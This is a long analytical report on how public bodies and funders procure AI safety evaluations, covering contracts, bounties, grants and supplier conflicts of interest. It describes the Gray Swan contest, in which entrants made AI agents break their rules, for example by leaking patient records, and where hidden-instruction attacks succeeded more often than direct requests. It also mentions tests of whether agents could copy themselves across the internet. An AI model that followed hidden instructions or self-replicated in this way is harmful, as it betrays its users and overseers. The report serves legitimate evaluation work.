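| Price | £2.5 million | £2.0 million |
| Social value mark | 50 | 80 |
| Points for quality | 59.5 | 49 |
| Points for price | 16 | 20 |
| Points for social value | 5 | 8 |
| Total score | 80.5 | 77 |

The specialist wins although it charges £500,000 more. The consultancy would have to cut its price to about £1.56 million, nearly 40% below the specialist's, to tie. If the department had put 50% on quality and 40% on price, the consultancy would have won by 83 to 79.5. A weighting of 70/20/10 is therefore sensible for work in which a cheap, badly designed test may be worth nothing.

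It only works, however, if the assessors are willing to give very different marks for quality. If they had given the consultancy 76 instead of 70, it would have won by 81.2 to 80.5. When assessors place every competent bid between 75 and 85, price and social value in effect decide the winner, whatever the official weights. A commissioner can guard against this by writing down in advance what a bid must contain to earn each mark, and by having at least two people who have built AI tests score the bids separately. It could also ask each finalist for a sample task and try it on a current model, since good writing can disguise a weak proposal more easily than a weak test.

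Ten points for social value can also decide a close contest. In the example, the consultancy's three-point advantage cancels out more than four marks for quality. Large firms can probably earn these points more easily than a ten-person research group can, so the commissioner should ask for benefits that a small supplier could provide, such as training for junior testers.

DSIT first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million, but the final figure was £5 million. The notice contains no explanation for the increase and no option to extend. The department may have had a good reason, such as adding a second year of work or setting a ceiling that it doesn't expect to reach. But a supplier that wouldn't assemble a team for £2.5 million might well have done so for £5 million. A commissioner that thinks a contract's value could double should tell all bidders the maximum and what would lead it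 to spend the extra money.

### Intermediaries

AISI has also paid companies to act as intermediaries between it and the people who write tests. In October 2024 DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small London company, for £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations (DSIT, 2025). AISI wanted to be able to run far more tests, and it wanted research on how models refuse harmful requests and how users get round those refusals.

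Using an intermediary let AISI run one competition instead of dozens, and small research groups presumably did not each have to join a government purchasing list. The department also chose a winner just 12 days after bids closed. In exchange, it gave up some control and a lot of openness. The notice does not show who wrote the evaluations, how many AISI received, or how much of the £2.3 million went to the people doing the work. An official who later finds a mistake in a test may have to go through the administrator to reach its author.

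Two months later DSIT (2025) awarded Capgemini, a large consultancy, £1.875 million to be AISI's "Strategic Business Partner". AISI wanted to stimulate the market for safety research, partly by contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations, and asked for a supplier that could support this flexibly and quickly. The contract ran for less than 15 weeks and cost nearly £130,000 a week. A big firm can put people on a project immediately, and Capgemini's contract began on the day of the award. But the published description contains nothing to count or inspect at the end, so an outsider cannot judge whether the contract was good value.

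Both contracts ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the British government's financial year. That may explain some of the hurry, since departments can lose money they haven't spent by then. Bidders also had little guidance on value, since the published range was zero to £5.3 million for the fund and zero to £4.5 million for the business partner. A commissioner using an intermediary should at least set the intermediary's fee separately from the money it passes on, and require it to report each final supplier's name, the amount paid and the work received.

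AISI took the opposite approach with its £545,000 contract for capture-the-flag tests. It knew what it wanted and bought it directly from a specialist. The notice lists the winner as "Rethinks Priorities" of San Francisco, presumably a misspelling of Rethink Priorities, whose British company won the larger contract while this one was still running. Starting small is a sensible way to try out a supplier, but it gives that supplier inside knowledge for the next competition. Seventeen other firms still bid in 2025. A commissioner can help such firms by giving every bidder a few finished tasks and a summary of what it learned from the first contract.

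### Awards without competition

On 2 October 2025 the department gave SaferAI, based in Paris, a £63,542.92 contract to review AISI's methods of assessing risk. It ran no competition. The only reason given in DSIT's *Justification* (2025) is an "absence of competition for technical reason".

A direct award can be reasonable for a job of this size, because a full competition might use up much of the money it saved. But the claim that only SaferAI could do the work needs more support. SaferAI's partners in the EU consortium include GovAI, which handles the consortium's threat modelling, so other organisations evidently work on closely related problems. Other details also make the notice seem unreliable. Its title is "Justification", which was apparently meant for another box. It gives both technical merit and price a weight of 100, and it lists a lowest and a highest offer even though there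 was only one tender.

The department handled a larger direct award better. It wanted Mila, a research institute in Montreal, to support the next International AI Safety Report, an expert review for which AISI provides the secretariat. In April 2025 the department explained in a transparency notice, *International Resource* (DSIT, 2025), that Mila had already helped deliver two editions under the same chair, Yoshua Bengio. The award notice for £720,000 followed 26 days later, so a rival that thought it could do the job had a chance to object before the deal was done. The extra weeks would matter little for a planned annual report, or for a review of methods like SaferAI's.

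An open competition can also produce a single bid. Often this is because the deadline was too short, the liability terms deterred suppliers, or the specification fitted only one firm, though the job may also be very specialised. Before signing, the commissioner should call a few suppliers that looked at the tender and ask why they didn't bid. If several give the same fixable reason, running the competition again may be cheaper than accepting the only bid.

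### How long awards take

The British notices include enough dates to compare how long DSIT took to choose a supplier with how long it took to tell the public. The table also includes a later call-off, in which DSIT (2026) hired RAND Europe for £348,959 to develop ways to monitor AI risks to critical national infrastructure.

| Supplier and work | Value | Bids closed to award | Award to public notice |
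|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, capture-the-flag tests | £545,000 | 103 days | 303 days |
| Smarter Society, evaluation fund | £2.3 million | 12 days | 353 days |
| Capgemini, business partner | £1.875 million | 37 days | 18 days |
| Rethink Priorities UK, cyber and autonomy | £5 million | Not published | 2 days |
| SaferAI, review of methods | £63,543 | No competition | Same day |
| RAND Europe, infrastructure risks | £348,959 | 14 days | 41 days |

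These times cover only the publicly recorded parts of the process, not writing the specification or waiting for bids. Even so, they allow a rough check on the earlier example, in which a commissioner needed 50 agent tasks within 26 weeks and a team took 16 weeks to write them. The example allowed six weeks for placing a call-off order. If bidders had two weeks to respond and the department then moved at the speed of the RAND award, placing the order would take four weeks. At the speed of the Capgemini award, it would take a little over seven, and the team would finish in week 24 with hardly any time for checking. With a wait of 103 days, the team would finish after week 32, when developers would already have released their new models.

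A large tender takes longer still. The AI Office issued its call in July 2025, bids closed on 25 August, and work on the sociotechnical lot began with a meeting in January 2026, about six months after the call. Some of that time is needed for a fair process in which losing bidders can complain, and a three-year programme can accommodate the delay. If a test has to be ready by a particular date, the commissioner should work backwards from that date before writing anything, and choose a different route if a tender would take too long.

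Awarding a contract quickly also leaves little time to check references or ask bidders about their other clients. The fund administrator had only 12 days between the close of bidding and the award. It seems better to save time elsewhere, for instance by booking assessors before the competition opens and sending bidders a draft contract with the specification.

### Telling the public who won

DSIT published the Smarter Society notice in October 2025, six months after the contract ended. It published the notice for the capture-the-flag tests two days after that contract ended. The two notices came out within a week of each other, which looks as if DSIT was clearing a backlog. Members of Parliament and journalists could not use either notice to ask about the work while it was under way, and other suppliers missed out on useful information about what AISI buys and what it pays. DSIT did much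 better with the RAND notice, which it published 41 days after the award.

Even a prompt notice helps only if people can find it. Each British notice carries a code for the type of purchase, and the six contracts in the table fall under five codes. The capture-the-flag tests are under "Surveillance system", so anyone searching for research contracts would miss them. The misspelled supplier name also makes it difficult to search by company.

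In Europe, the winners announced many of the awards themselves. FAR.AI announced its award on 2 February 2026, and SecureBio did so the next day. A few days later, Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* that it had won the sociotechnical lot. It named its partners, including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford, and said the work would run to the end of 2028. FAR.AI also said it would do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, but did not name the lead contractor.

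None of the suppliers' announcements gave a price or pointed to an official award notice. They also don't show who won the hacking, loss-of-control and agent-software lots, who leads the work on manipulation, or what any of the six contracts is worth. Suppliers have good reason to publicise a win, but less reason to mention how many bids they beat or how much they are charging. A regulator that may use these tests against some of the world's richest companies should publish those facts itself, no later than the day it lets the winners announce their contracts.

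The American purchases are easier to follow in some respects, because federal databases record individual orders as well as ceilings. Commercial copies of these databases support the figures for SecureBio and Analygence, though the copies can be out of date or contain errors. Signature Science's $3 million ceiling comes from the company's own announcement, which does not mention any order. Until an order appears in the federal data, the agreement shows only that NIST was willing to buy from the company.

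## Running bounties, challenges and grant programmes

Bounties, challenges and grant calls are open to people the commissioner does not know, so their published rules have to settle most of what a commissioner would negotiate with a single chosen supplier in a contract. Those rules largely determine how much unpaid work applicants do and whether anything usable remains when the funding ends. AISI has run or sponsored all three types of programme since late 2024.

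### AISI's bounty for agent tests

The AI Security Institute announced a bounty on 5 November 2024 for tests of whether an AI agent could do risky things without human help, such as copying itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license agent scaffolds that made models better at planning, coding and carrying out tasks.

Entrants began by sending in a design. The AI Security Institute moved the deadline for designs from 30 November to 14 December because more people were interested than it had expected. A member of its technical staff was to review each design, and entrants would get feedback by 19 January 2025. Those who passed would receive £2,000 for computing, agree on a timetable and build the test, with more feedback along the way. Finished work was due by 15 March.

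AISI would pay in full only if the finished test met its criteria. It expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, or £3,000–15,000 for a successful task, with more for exceptional work. At those rates, a task would take roughly 30 to 75 hours to build.

Some of AISI's arrangements were cheap ways to avoid wasted effort. It gave entrants a written standard and template code so that their tests would fit its software. It held two online question sessions and published the recordings. It offered to introduce people with similar ideas, and promised to tell builders as early as it could how likely they were to be paid.

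Payment by the hour is harder to get right, because only the entrant knows how many hours the work took. AISI said it would consider the development time a task required as well as its quality, so staff presumably had to estimate how long a competent person would have needed. Agreeing on a figure when approving the design would be simpler, because the entrant would then know what a successful task pays and have no reason to work slowly or exaggerate their hours.

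AISI does not appear to have published the results, including how many designs it received, how many tests it accepted or what it spent. The money may have come through Smarter Society, the fund administrator that DSIT had hired a month earlier, but this is a guess based on timing. Smarter Society's contract ended 16 days after the bounty's last submission date. Those figures, along with the number of designs that passed, would have helped the next commissioner decide what to offer.

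### How large a bounty has to be

Suppose a task costs £6,000 to build and the commissioner accepts 40% of the tasks it receives. These numbers, like the others in this example, are only an illustration. Dividing the cost by the share accepted, as for a prize, gives

break-even bounty = £6,000 ÷ 0.4 = £15,000.

Now add a proposal stage like AISI's. A proposal costs £300 to write, half of the proposals pass, and the commissioner accepts 80% of the tasks that entrants go on to build. Every entrant pays for a proposal but only half pay for a build, so the average cost of entering is £300 + 0.5 × £6,000 = £3,300. The chance of being paid is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as before. So

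break-even bounty = £3,300 ÷ 0.4 = £8,250.

The bounty falls by 45% although entrants are no more likely to win. Most of those who lose now lose £300 instead of £6,000.

This is close to the best case, however, because it assumes that reviewers never reject a design that would have worked. If four of ten entrants can build an acceptable task and five get through review, the commissioner can accept four of the five tasks (80%) only if reviewers let through all four capable entrants. The table shows the results when reviewers do worse.

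| Ten entrants, four of them capable | Tasks built | Tasks accepted | Break-even bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proposal stage | 10 | 4 | £15,000 |
| Reviewers pass all four capable entrants | 5 | 4 | £8,250 |
| Reviewers miss one of the four | 5 | 3 | £11,000 |
| Reviewers choose at random | 5 | 2 | £16,500 |

A proposal stage makes things slightly worse if reviewers choose at random, since every applicant has written a proposal for nothing. But the reviewers don't need to be very good. The stage is worthwhile once the commissioner accepts more than 44% of the built tasks, compared with 40% without it. This calculation leaves out staff time, which matters if hundreds of people apply.

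If AISI's £2,000 for computing covers part of the £6,000, a builder risks only £4,000 and the break-even bounty drops to £5,750. But the commissioner pays the £2,000 to five builders for every four tasks it accepts, which adds £2,500 per accepted task and brings its total back to £8,250. The advance moves risk from entrants to the commissioner without saving any money. It is probably still worth paying, because a student or a small charity may be unable to risk £6,000, however good the odds.

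In the best case, an entrant needs about £1.38 for every £1 of building cost. Someone who usually earns £75 an hour would need £103, near the bottom of AISI's range, and a specialist who usually earns £150 would need £206, just above the top. AISI could therefore expect good junior engineers to enter for the money, but senior security researchers would probably need another reason.

### The Gray Swan red-teaming challenge

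While entrants were finishing their bounty tasks, AISI was sponsoring a public contest to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan, a security company that works for AI developers, ran the contest on its website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by researchers at Gray Swan, AISI and elsewhere, describes 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a rule that entrants had to make the agent break. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and entrants had to make it reveal someone else's records.

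The organisers hid the names of the 22 models and released new scenarios each week. An AI system quickly judged each claimed success, and AISI staff ruled on appeals. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, helped with the judging. AISI was the main sponsor, and contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers raised the prize fund to $171,800, according to Gray Swan (2025).

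Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Two simple figures follow:

success rate = 62,000 ÷ 1,800,000 = 3.4%

prize money per success = $171,800 ÷ 62,000 = $2.77

A 3.4% success rate understates the chance that a determined attacker gets through, because entrants could try as often as they liked and eventually broke every model in every type of scenario. The rate also depends on who took part and how much they experimented, and it does not measure how much harm a success would do outside a simulation. Another table in the paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, presumably because it counts or averages attempts differently. In that table, instructions hidden in material that the agent reads succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

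Comparisons between models have similar problems. Attack success rates in Gray Swan's challenge ranged from 1.5% for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.5% for Meta's Llama 3.3. OpenAI's o3 was added near the end and received about 14,000 attempts, while most models received 60,000 or more. The attackers had weeks of practice by then, which may have raised o3's rate, according to the paper. To rank models, a commissioner should expose all of them to the same attackers over the same period.

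The $2.77 figure covers only the prizes, not the website, the computing, the judges' time or the entrants' work. It also counts every success as a separate discovery, although many must have been close copies. With 22 models and 44 scenarios there were 968 possible pairings, so entrants broke each one about 64 times on average. To make a reusable benchmark, the researchers kept at most five attacks for each pairing, 4,700 in total. The prize money comes to about $37 per selected attack, still very little compared with a specialist's day rate.

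The challenge produced knowledge that would have been difficult to specify in a contract. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and more capable models were not consistently harder to break. The leaderboard was less informative because the top five entrants all finished with 924 counted successes. That equals 44 scenarios on 21 models, so they had probably reached the maximum, leaving speed to decide the order. A harder set of scenarios would have separated them by skill.

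Developers got a lot in return for their contributions. Gray Swan gave the sponsoring companies the full set of attacks to use in their own tests, and it kept seven of the 22 models anonymous at their developers' request. The public paid for part of the contest but could not learn how those seven models did. A commissioner could include a model only if its developer agrees to have it named, perhaps after a few months.

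Gray Swan has since turned the format into a series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, with AISI, CAISSI and several developers as partners. The rounds focus on hidden instructions that could make an agent leak data or send money. Regular rounds are useful because a list of attacks from March 2025 soon goes out of date as developers fix known weaknesses and release new models.

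### SafeBench and prizes for finished benchmarks

SafeBench was a competition that offered prizes for designing AI safety tests. The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, opened it in March 2024 with money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and gave entrants 11 months. The center's newsletter announcing the winners, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, reports nearly 100 entries. Three won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each, for a total of $250,000.

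The judges considered how clearly a benchmark measured safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to score. Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, won a first prize, as did AgentDojo, which tests how agents handle untrustworthy data. BioLP-bench, which tests whether a model can find and correct mistakes in laboratory instructions, won a second prize.

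It is unclear how much of this work the prize caused. Expected winnings averaged a little over $2,500 per entry, far less than it costs to build a serious benchmark. *$250K in Prizes*, the competition announcement, also allowed people to submit papers they had already written, as long as they had published them after the launch. By the time Cybench won, a grant from another funder had helped it succeed, and both the British and American institutes had already used it.

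Such a prize can still persuade researchers to tidy up their work and release it. SafeBench required entrants to publish their code and data unless these were dangerous. Publication makes a benchmark easy for anyone to run, but it also lets developers see the questions. A commissioner should therefore use this kind of prize to spread good methods, and keep any questions it plans to use on future models out of the competition.

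### The terms of AISI's Challenge Fund

Grants pay for work that researchers haven't done yet. AISI launched its Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 with £5 million, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. At £50,000–200,000 each, the fund could support 25 to 100 projects. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply, but ordinary companies could not.

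Applicants first submitted an eligibility statement and a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then worked with an AISI "research sponsor" to develop a full application. This probably improves the proposals and catches projects that AISI could never use. It also gives the sponsor a stake in the bid, so a different member of staff should score it. AISI prioritised research that would not happen without the grant. This is a sensible aim but hard to check, since every applicant has a reason to say their research depends on the grant.

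Successful applicants report on their spending and results and attend regular progress meetings. The published terms differ on when they are paid. The AI Security Institute (AISI) website sets monthly payment in arrears, with one advance payment allowed in exceptional cases. AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund*, on the government's grants website, says that payment comes at the end of the project, once AISI approves a final report, though earlier part-payments are possible.

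For a one-year project costing £200,000, a supplier paid monthly in arrears has to find about £17,000 before the first payment arrives, while one paid at the end has to find the whole £200,000. A large university could manage either, but a charity with four employees could not manage payment at the end. The timetables differ too. The government listing allows 12 weeks for shortlisting and another 12 after the full application, plus the time needed to write it, instead of eight to ten weeks to a decision. Small organisations may reasonably wait to apply until they know which terms are right.

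### ARIA pays both sides

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has designed a programme that tests its grantees' work as they go. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call that opened in May 2026, ARIA asks for security software that comes with a mathematical proof that the program can only behave in ways its specification allows. A computer has to be able to check the proof. People have found such proofs extremely slow to write, and ARIA wants to know whether AI can make them practical for important systems, such as the software that isolates one customer's data from another's.

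ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build the software, at £2.5–3.5 million each, and one "red team" to attack it, for £2–3 million. The teams work in eight-week cycles. The blue teams build for six weeks while the red team watches. The red team then has a week to break what they built, and the blue teams spend the last week studying its report and choosing their next target.

The software is worth attacking even though it comes with a proof, because the specification may be wrong. A program can do exactly what its designers wrote down and still have a weakness they didn't think of. With six weeks of access, the red team is much more likely to find such a weakness than a stranger would be.

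ARIA also pays the two sides differently. Blue teams get research grants because nobody knows how much they can prove. The red team gets a service contract, with acceptance criteria and payments tied to each cycle, because ARIA can specify what a thorough attack and a clear report should include. No organisation can do both jobs. The red team's income comes from ARIA rather than from the teams it criticises, which removes an obvious reason to soften its criticism.

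The cost seems reasonable. If four blue teams each complete seven cycles before the programme ends in November 2027, £2.5 million pays for 28 attacks at about £90,000 each. Relying on a single red team is riskier, because anything it doesn't know how to attack will go untested in every project. ARIA could reduce that risk by inviting a few outsiders to attack the most important systems, or by offering a public bounty at the end.

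Commissioners can copy the design, but there is no evidence yet that it produces better software. ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026, but in November it was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* page to announce the winners "in the coming months", and it was still accepting blue-team proposals.

### Philanthropic calls

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been unusually specific about the tests it wants. Its now-closed call, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, asked for agent tasks that were directly relevant to catastrophic risks, hard enough to challenge world-class experts and preferably long enough to take them days. A high score had to be good evidence that a model could do the real task, and a low score good evidence that it couldn't. Coefficient Giving also wanted researchers to keep some questions private and measure whether models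 did better on the public ones, since a better score on those can reveal that a model has seen the answers.

Coefficient Giving suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on an expression of interest, and expected a full proposal to take two to six hours. It did not plan to give feedback on most expressions of interest, which is fair when an applicant has spent an hour but would be much less fair to someone who had spent two weeks building a task.

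Schmidt Sciences asked for the same kind of argument in a much larger programme, its call on trustworthy AI, which closed in May 2026. The call offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1–5 million in another, for one to three years. Its aims included a better science of evaluations, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. According to a copy of the call on Granted AI, a funding website, benchmark proposals are uncompetitive without a credible case that the benchmark measures what it is meant to. Applicants also had to explain what the funder would learn if the project failed, which public grant-makers could ask too.

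Other calls suit smaller or more specialised projects. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* offers $4.5–5.5 million a year for AI security tools, and Foresight aims to decide within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline. Companies can apply if they explain why they need a grant. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a 2026 call for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, with grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million. Google DeepMind helps fund this call, and AI developers also help fund the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund.

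Private funders can change their plans quickly, and applicants may lose out. Coefficient Giving stopped accepting proposals on AI for forecasting on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later it announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down the fund behind the call and would probably support fewer projects than planned. It also closed its call on AI governance in January and, according to its *Request for Proposals* on that subject, moved staff time towards finding important gaps itself. That may well be a better use of experts' time, but it makes it harder for unknown researchers to get noticed.

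Public funders change their plans too. ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award after a first phase that funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. The teams lost the chance to win the award, but ARIA had paid them for their work. Any funder that asks for a proposal of that size should pay teams to write it.

### Unpaid work and duplication

The Gray Swan challenge shows how much unpaid work a contest can attract. Only 161 people, about 8% of entrants, won money, and the top ten won 31% of it. If each attempt took one minute, which is a guess, entrants put in 30,000 hours and earned an average of $5.73 an hour, a rate few security specialists would accept in a job.

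That doesn't make the contest exploitative. People could stop whenever they liked, and many presumably enjoyed it or wanted to learn. The ten best also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI, which could be worth more than the prizes to someone without the usual qualifications. The objection is much stronger when entrants must work for weeks before learning whether they have any chance. People without savings are less able to take that risk, so the commissioner also loses some good candidates.

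The best approach is to pay entrants as they make progress. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this on a large scale in a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Seven of 90 teams reached the final, according to CyberScoop, and Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that each finalist received $2 million one year before the final. Those payments totalled $14 million, nearly half of the planned prize money. In the final, the teams' systems found 77% and repaired 61% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. A small commissioner can do the same by paying a few hundred pounds for every design that passes review.

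Whether duplicated work is a problem depends on what the commissioner is buying. If 200 people separately find the same way past a safeguard, that is evidence that criminals would find it too. But when five teams build nearly identical hacking tasks, four have mostly wasted their time. A proposal stage lets staff notice the overlap before anyone starts building, then ask the teams to combine, as AISI offered to arrange, or steer some towards subjects nobody has chosen. Prizes for being first, which Gray Swan also gave, reward people for exploring.

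### Papers nobody can run, and tools nobody maintains

Researchers can complete a grant as promised and still leave behind only a paper, some untidy code and a test that nobody else can run. Progress reports and meetings don't prevent this, because a project can look healthy in both. Grants can also produce tests that other organisations use. Coefficient Giving's earlier grants produced Cybench and LAB-Bench (a set of biology research tasks), and the British and American institutes used both to test models before release.

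The funder should ask for working software from the start. Coefficient Giving treated compatibility with common testing tools such as Inspect as a bonus, but a funder that plans to run the test itself should require it. The funder could also hold back the last 15% of the grant until one of its own staff has run the test on a new model using only the written instructions. The final payment will only work as an incentive if the earlier ones cover the researchers' wages, because otherwise small teams will run out of money before they finish.

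Maintaining a test is harder, since most researchers move on when a grant ends and a prize pays only once. Somebody has to replace the easy questions, fix errors and keep the software working with new models. Even a well-made test can lose its value quickly. When Coefficient Giving wrote its call for harder tests, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

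ARIA's security programme lets blue teams own the software they build but requires them to publish the specifications and proofs. If a team takes no steps towards selling or using its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or make the team release the software. This keeps useful work from going unused, but it provides no money for maintenance.

ARIA budgeted for upkeep in a separate project. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a search for one partner to run a testing arena for three years, for about £10 million. The first contract lasts 12 months, and ARIA can extend it if the partner does well. A smaller commissioner could use a grant or bounty to find a good test, then give its authors a modest annual contract to maintain it. Once the best models pass nearly every task, the commissioner should end that contract and spend the money on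 a harder test.

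## Checking suppliers for conflicts of interest

A commissioner needs to know who else pays its supplier. An organisational conflict of interest exists when a supplier's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. In AI testing, a conflicted supplier is usually one that trains models itself, or that a developer owns, funds or keeps in business. Such a supplier may do excellent work, but outsiders can rarely repeat a test that uses secret questions, so they have to take much of the result on trust.

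### Three kinds of conflict in US law

American procurement lawyers sort these conflicts into unequal access to information, biased ground rules and impaired objectivity.

Unequal access to information means that a supplier has learned something from government work that its competitors can't find out. For instance, a firm that has run an institute's first round of hacking tests can write a better bid for the second round than a newcomer can. In AI testing, a firm that holds secret test questions may also sell training data to developers. If close copies of the questions end up in that data, the models will essentially have been trained on the test.

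The problem of biased ground rules arises when a supplier helps write the rules of a contest and has a stake in who wins. For example, an agency might ask a firm to draft a technical standard for testing AI agents, and the firm might base it on its own software, so that every other bidder has to adapt. In a contest between models, a supplier might count refusing a dangerous question as a wrong answer, which lowers the scores of cautious models and may help a developer the supplier depends on.

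A supplier has impaired objectivity when its own interests depend on the judgement it gives. The clearest example is a company that scores its owner's model, or a rival's. This can bias the scores even if nobody cheats, because engineers who work with one model every day know which settings bring out its best performance, and they may look harder for marking errors when that model does badly.

The rules on organisational conflicts have long been in Part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook. They direct contracting officers to look for significant conflicts early, and to avoid, neutralise or mitigate them before awarding a contract. In December 2022 Congress ordered updated definitions of the three kinds of conflict, with examples, according to the law firm Schwabe. Officials published a draft in the Federal Register in January 2025 (*Federal Acquisition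 Regulation*, 2025). An earlier draft from 2011, withdrawn ten years later, would have let agencies accept the risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver, according to Inside Government Contracts (2025).

The Trump administration then began rewriting the whole regulation. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council's *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025) announced a new Part 3, on improper business practices and personal conflicts, that September. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that the new text does not include the January draft, and both Schwabe and Crowell & Moring report that the council planned to deal with it later. The rewrite therefore did not supply the definitions that Congress had requested almost three years earlier. Officials should check for a newer rule before relying on the old ones.

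These rules also leave a large gap for AI testing, because they cover procurement contracts and a CRADA is not one. The CRADA statute requires agencies to review the standards of conduct for their own employees, but it doesn't appear to require them to examine a partner's business interests. A laboratory can add that requirement to the agreement. If it doesn't, a company can help the government test AI models under lighter conflict rules than it would face as a paid contractor.

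### British and European duties

The UK Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, requires public bodies to take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts of interest and keep them under review. A public body must prepare a conflicts assessment before it publishes a tender notice. It must exclude a bidder if a conflict gives that bidder an unfair advantage that cannot be removed, or if the bidder refuses to take the steps needed to remove the advantage.

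The Act defines conflicts of interest narrowly, as those of ministers and people who act for the public body or influence its decisions. This clearly covers a consultant who helps write a specification and owns shares in a bidder, but it may not cover a winning bidder that will later score its owner's model, because nobody on the buyer's side has an interest in the award. AISI has also bought much of its outside work through a type of purchasing system that probably falls under the older 2015 regulations, which also focus on the buyer's staff. A British commissioner that wants protection from a biased evaluator should therefore write that protection into the contract.

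The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs the Commission's own spending, addresses the problem more directly. Before awarding a contract, the Commission must check that the bidder has no conflicting interests that could harm its performance of the contract. It must also reject a bidder that helped prepare the tender documents if this distorts competition and the distortion can't be remedied any other way.

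The EU AI Act is stricter about people who judge models. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel whose members must publish a declaration of interests and be independent of every provider (a company that puts AI systems or general-purpose models on the market). Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they must meet the same criteria. A company that is 49% owned by a developer would find it very hard to qualify.

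Article 92 covers experts who carry out evaluations, but it is less clear whether it covers a contractor that only builds the test. The two jobs overlap in the AI Office's contracts. Technopolis Group, for example, expects to develop tools for enforcing the Act and to carry out evaluations when the office asks. The AI Office would be wise to apply the stricter Article 92 standard to anyone whose work might be used in a case against a developer, since the developer's lawyers will look for conflicts of interest.

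### Scale AI and the US institute

Scale AI's main business is supplying training data to AI developers. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, chose it as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, so the institute could not pay Scale.

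The institute and Scale's research lab were to develop tests together, and Scale would run them on models that developers volunteered. Scale AI described this as the government creating benchmarks and "independent entities" doing the technical testing. Developers could take a test once and choose whether to share the results with the institute. That choice is a weakness whoever does the testing, because developers can withhold bad results, which makes the results the institute sees better than the full set.

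Scale already had a conflict of interest at this point. It worked with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, and Google was its largest customer, according to Fortune (2025). These companies' models were among those a US institute would most want to test.

The conflict became much sharper four months later, when Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, as Fortune reported. That price values the whole company at about $29 billion ($14.3 billion ÷ 0.49). Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) cites unnamed sources for a slightly higher price and describes the stake as non-voting. A Scale spokesperson also said that Meta would have no voting power, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. By October 2026 he was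 Meta's chief AI officer, according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026).

Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so Meta cannot use them to choose Scale's directors or overrule its other owners. But Scale has other reasons to please Meta. Scale said the deal would "substantially expand" their commercial relationship, and a page on Scale AI's website, *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, advertises Scale's work on Meta's models. A good score for one of those models would also reflect well on Scale's training data. Scale has similar reasons to please its other customers, and the same page claims that 90% of leading developers use Scale. A commissioner therefore has to consider whether Scale might favour Meta over Meta's rivals, and whether it might be too lenient with developers in general.

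Scale tried to reassure its customers within days. In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or other customers' confidential data. They also said that Wang would take no part in daily operations and that the company's conflict rules included recusal. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told an interviewer that Meta had no "preferential access" to anything, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Scale has since appointed a new chief executive, Francis deSouza, so a commissioner should want such promises written into a contract rather than made in an interview.

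In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark to come out of the agreement. It has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, chosen because the knowledge could be used for good or harm. Experts assembled the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, FedScoop reports. The roughly 30 leading models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models often identified that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

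The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the 2025 agreement provided for joint development of the tests. It is not publicly clear who chose the models and their settings, who decided how refusals would count, or whether CAISSI checked any of the scores. These decisions could easily change a ranking. It is also unclear whether Scale scored any of Meta's models. A list of 30 leading models with none from Meta would be surprising, but FedScoop's report does not name the models. The report also does not mention Meta's stake or any safeguards around the scoring. Scale's research blog had no post about DualChem as of 5 November 2026, though the company may have published details elsewhere.

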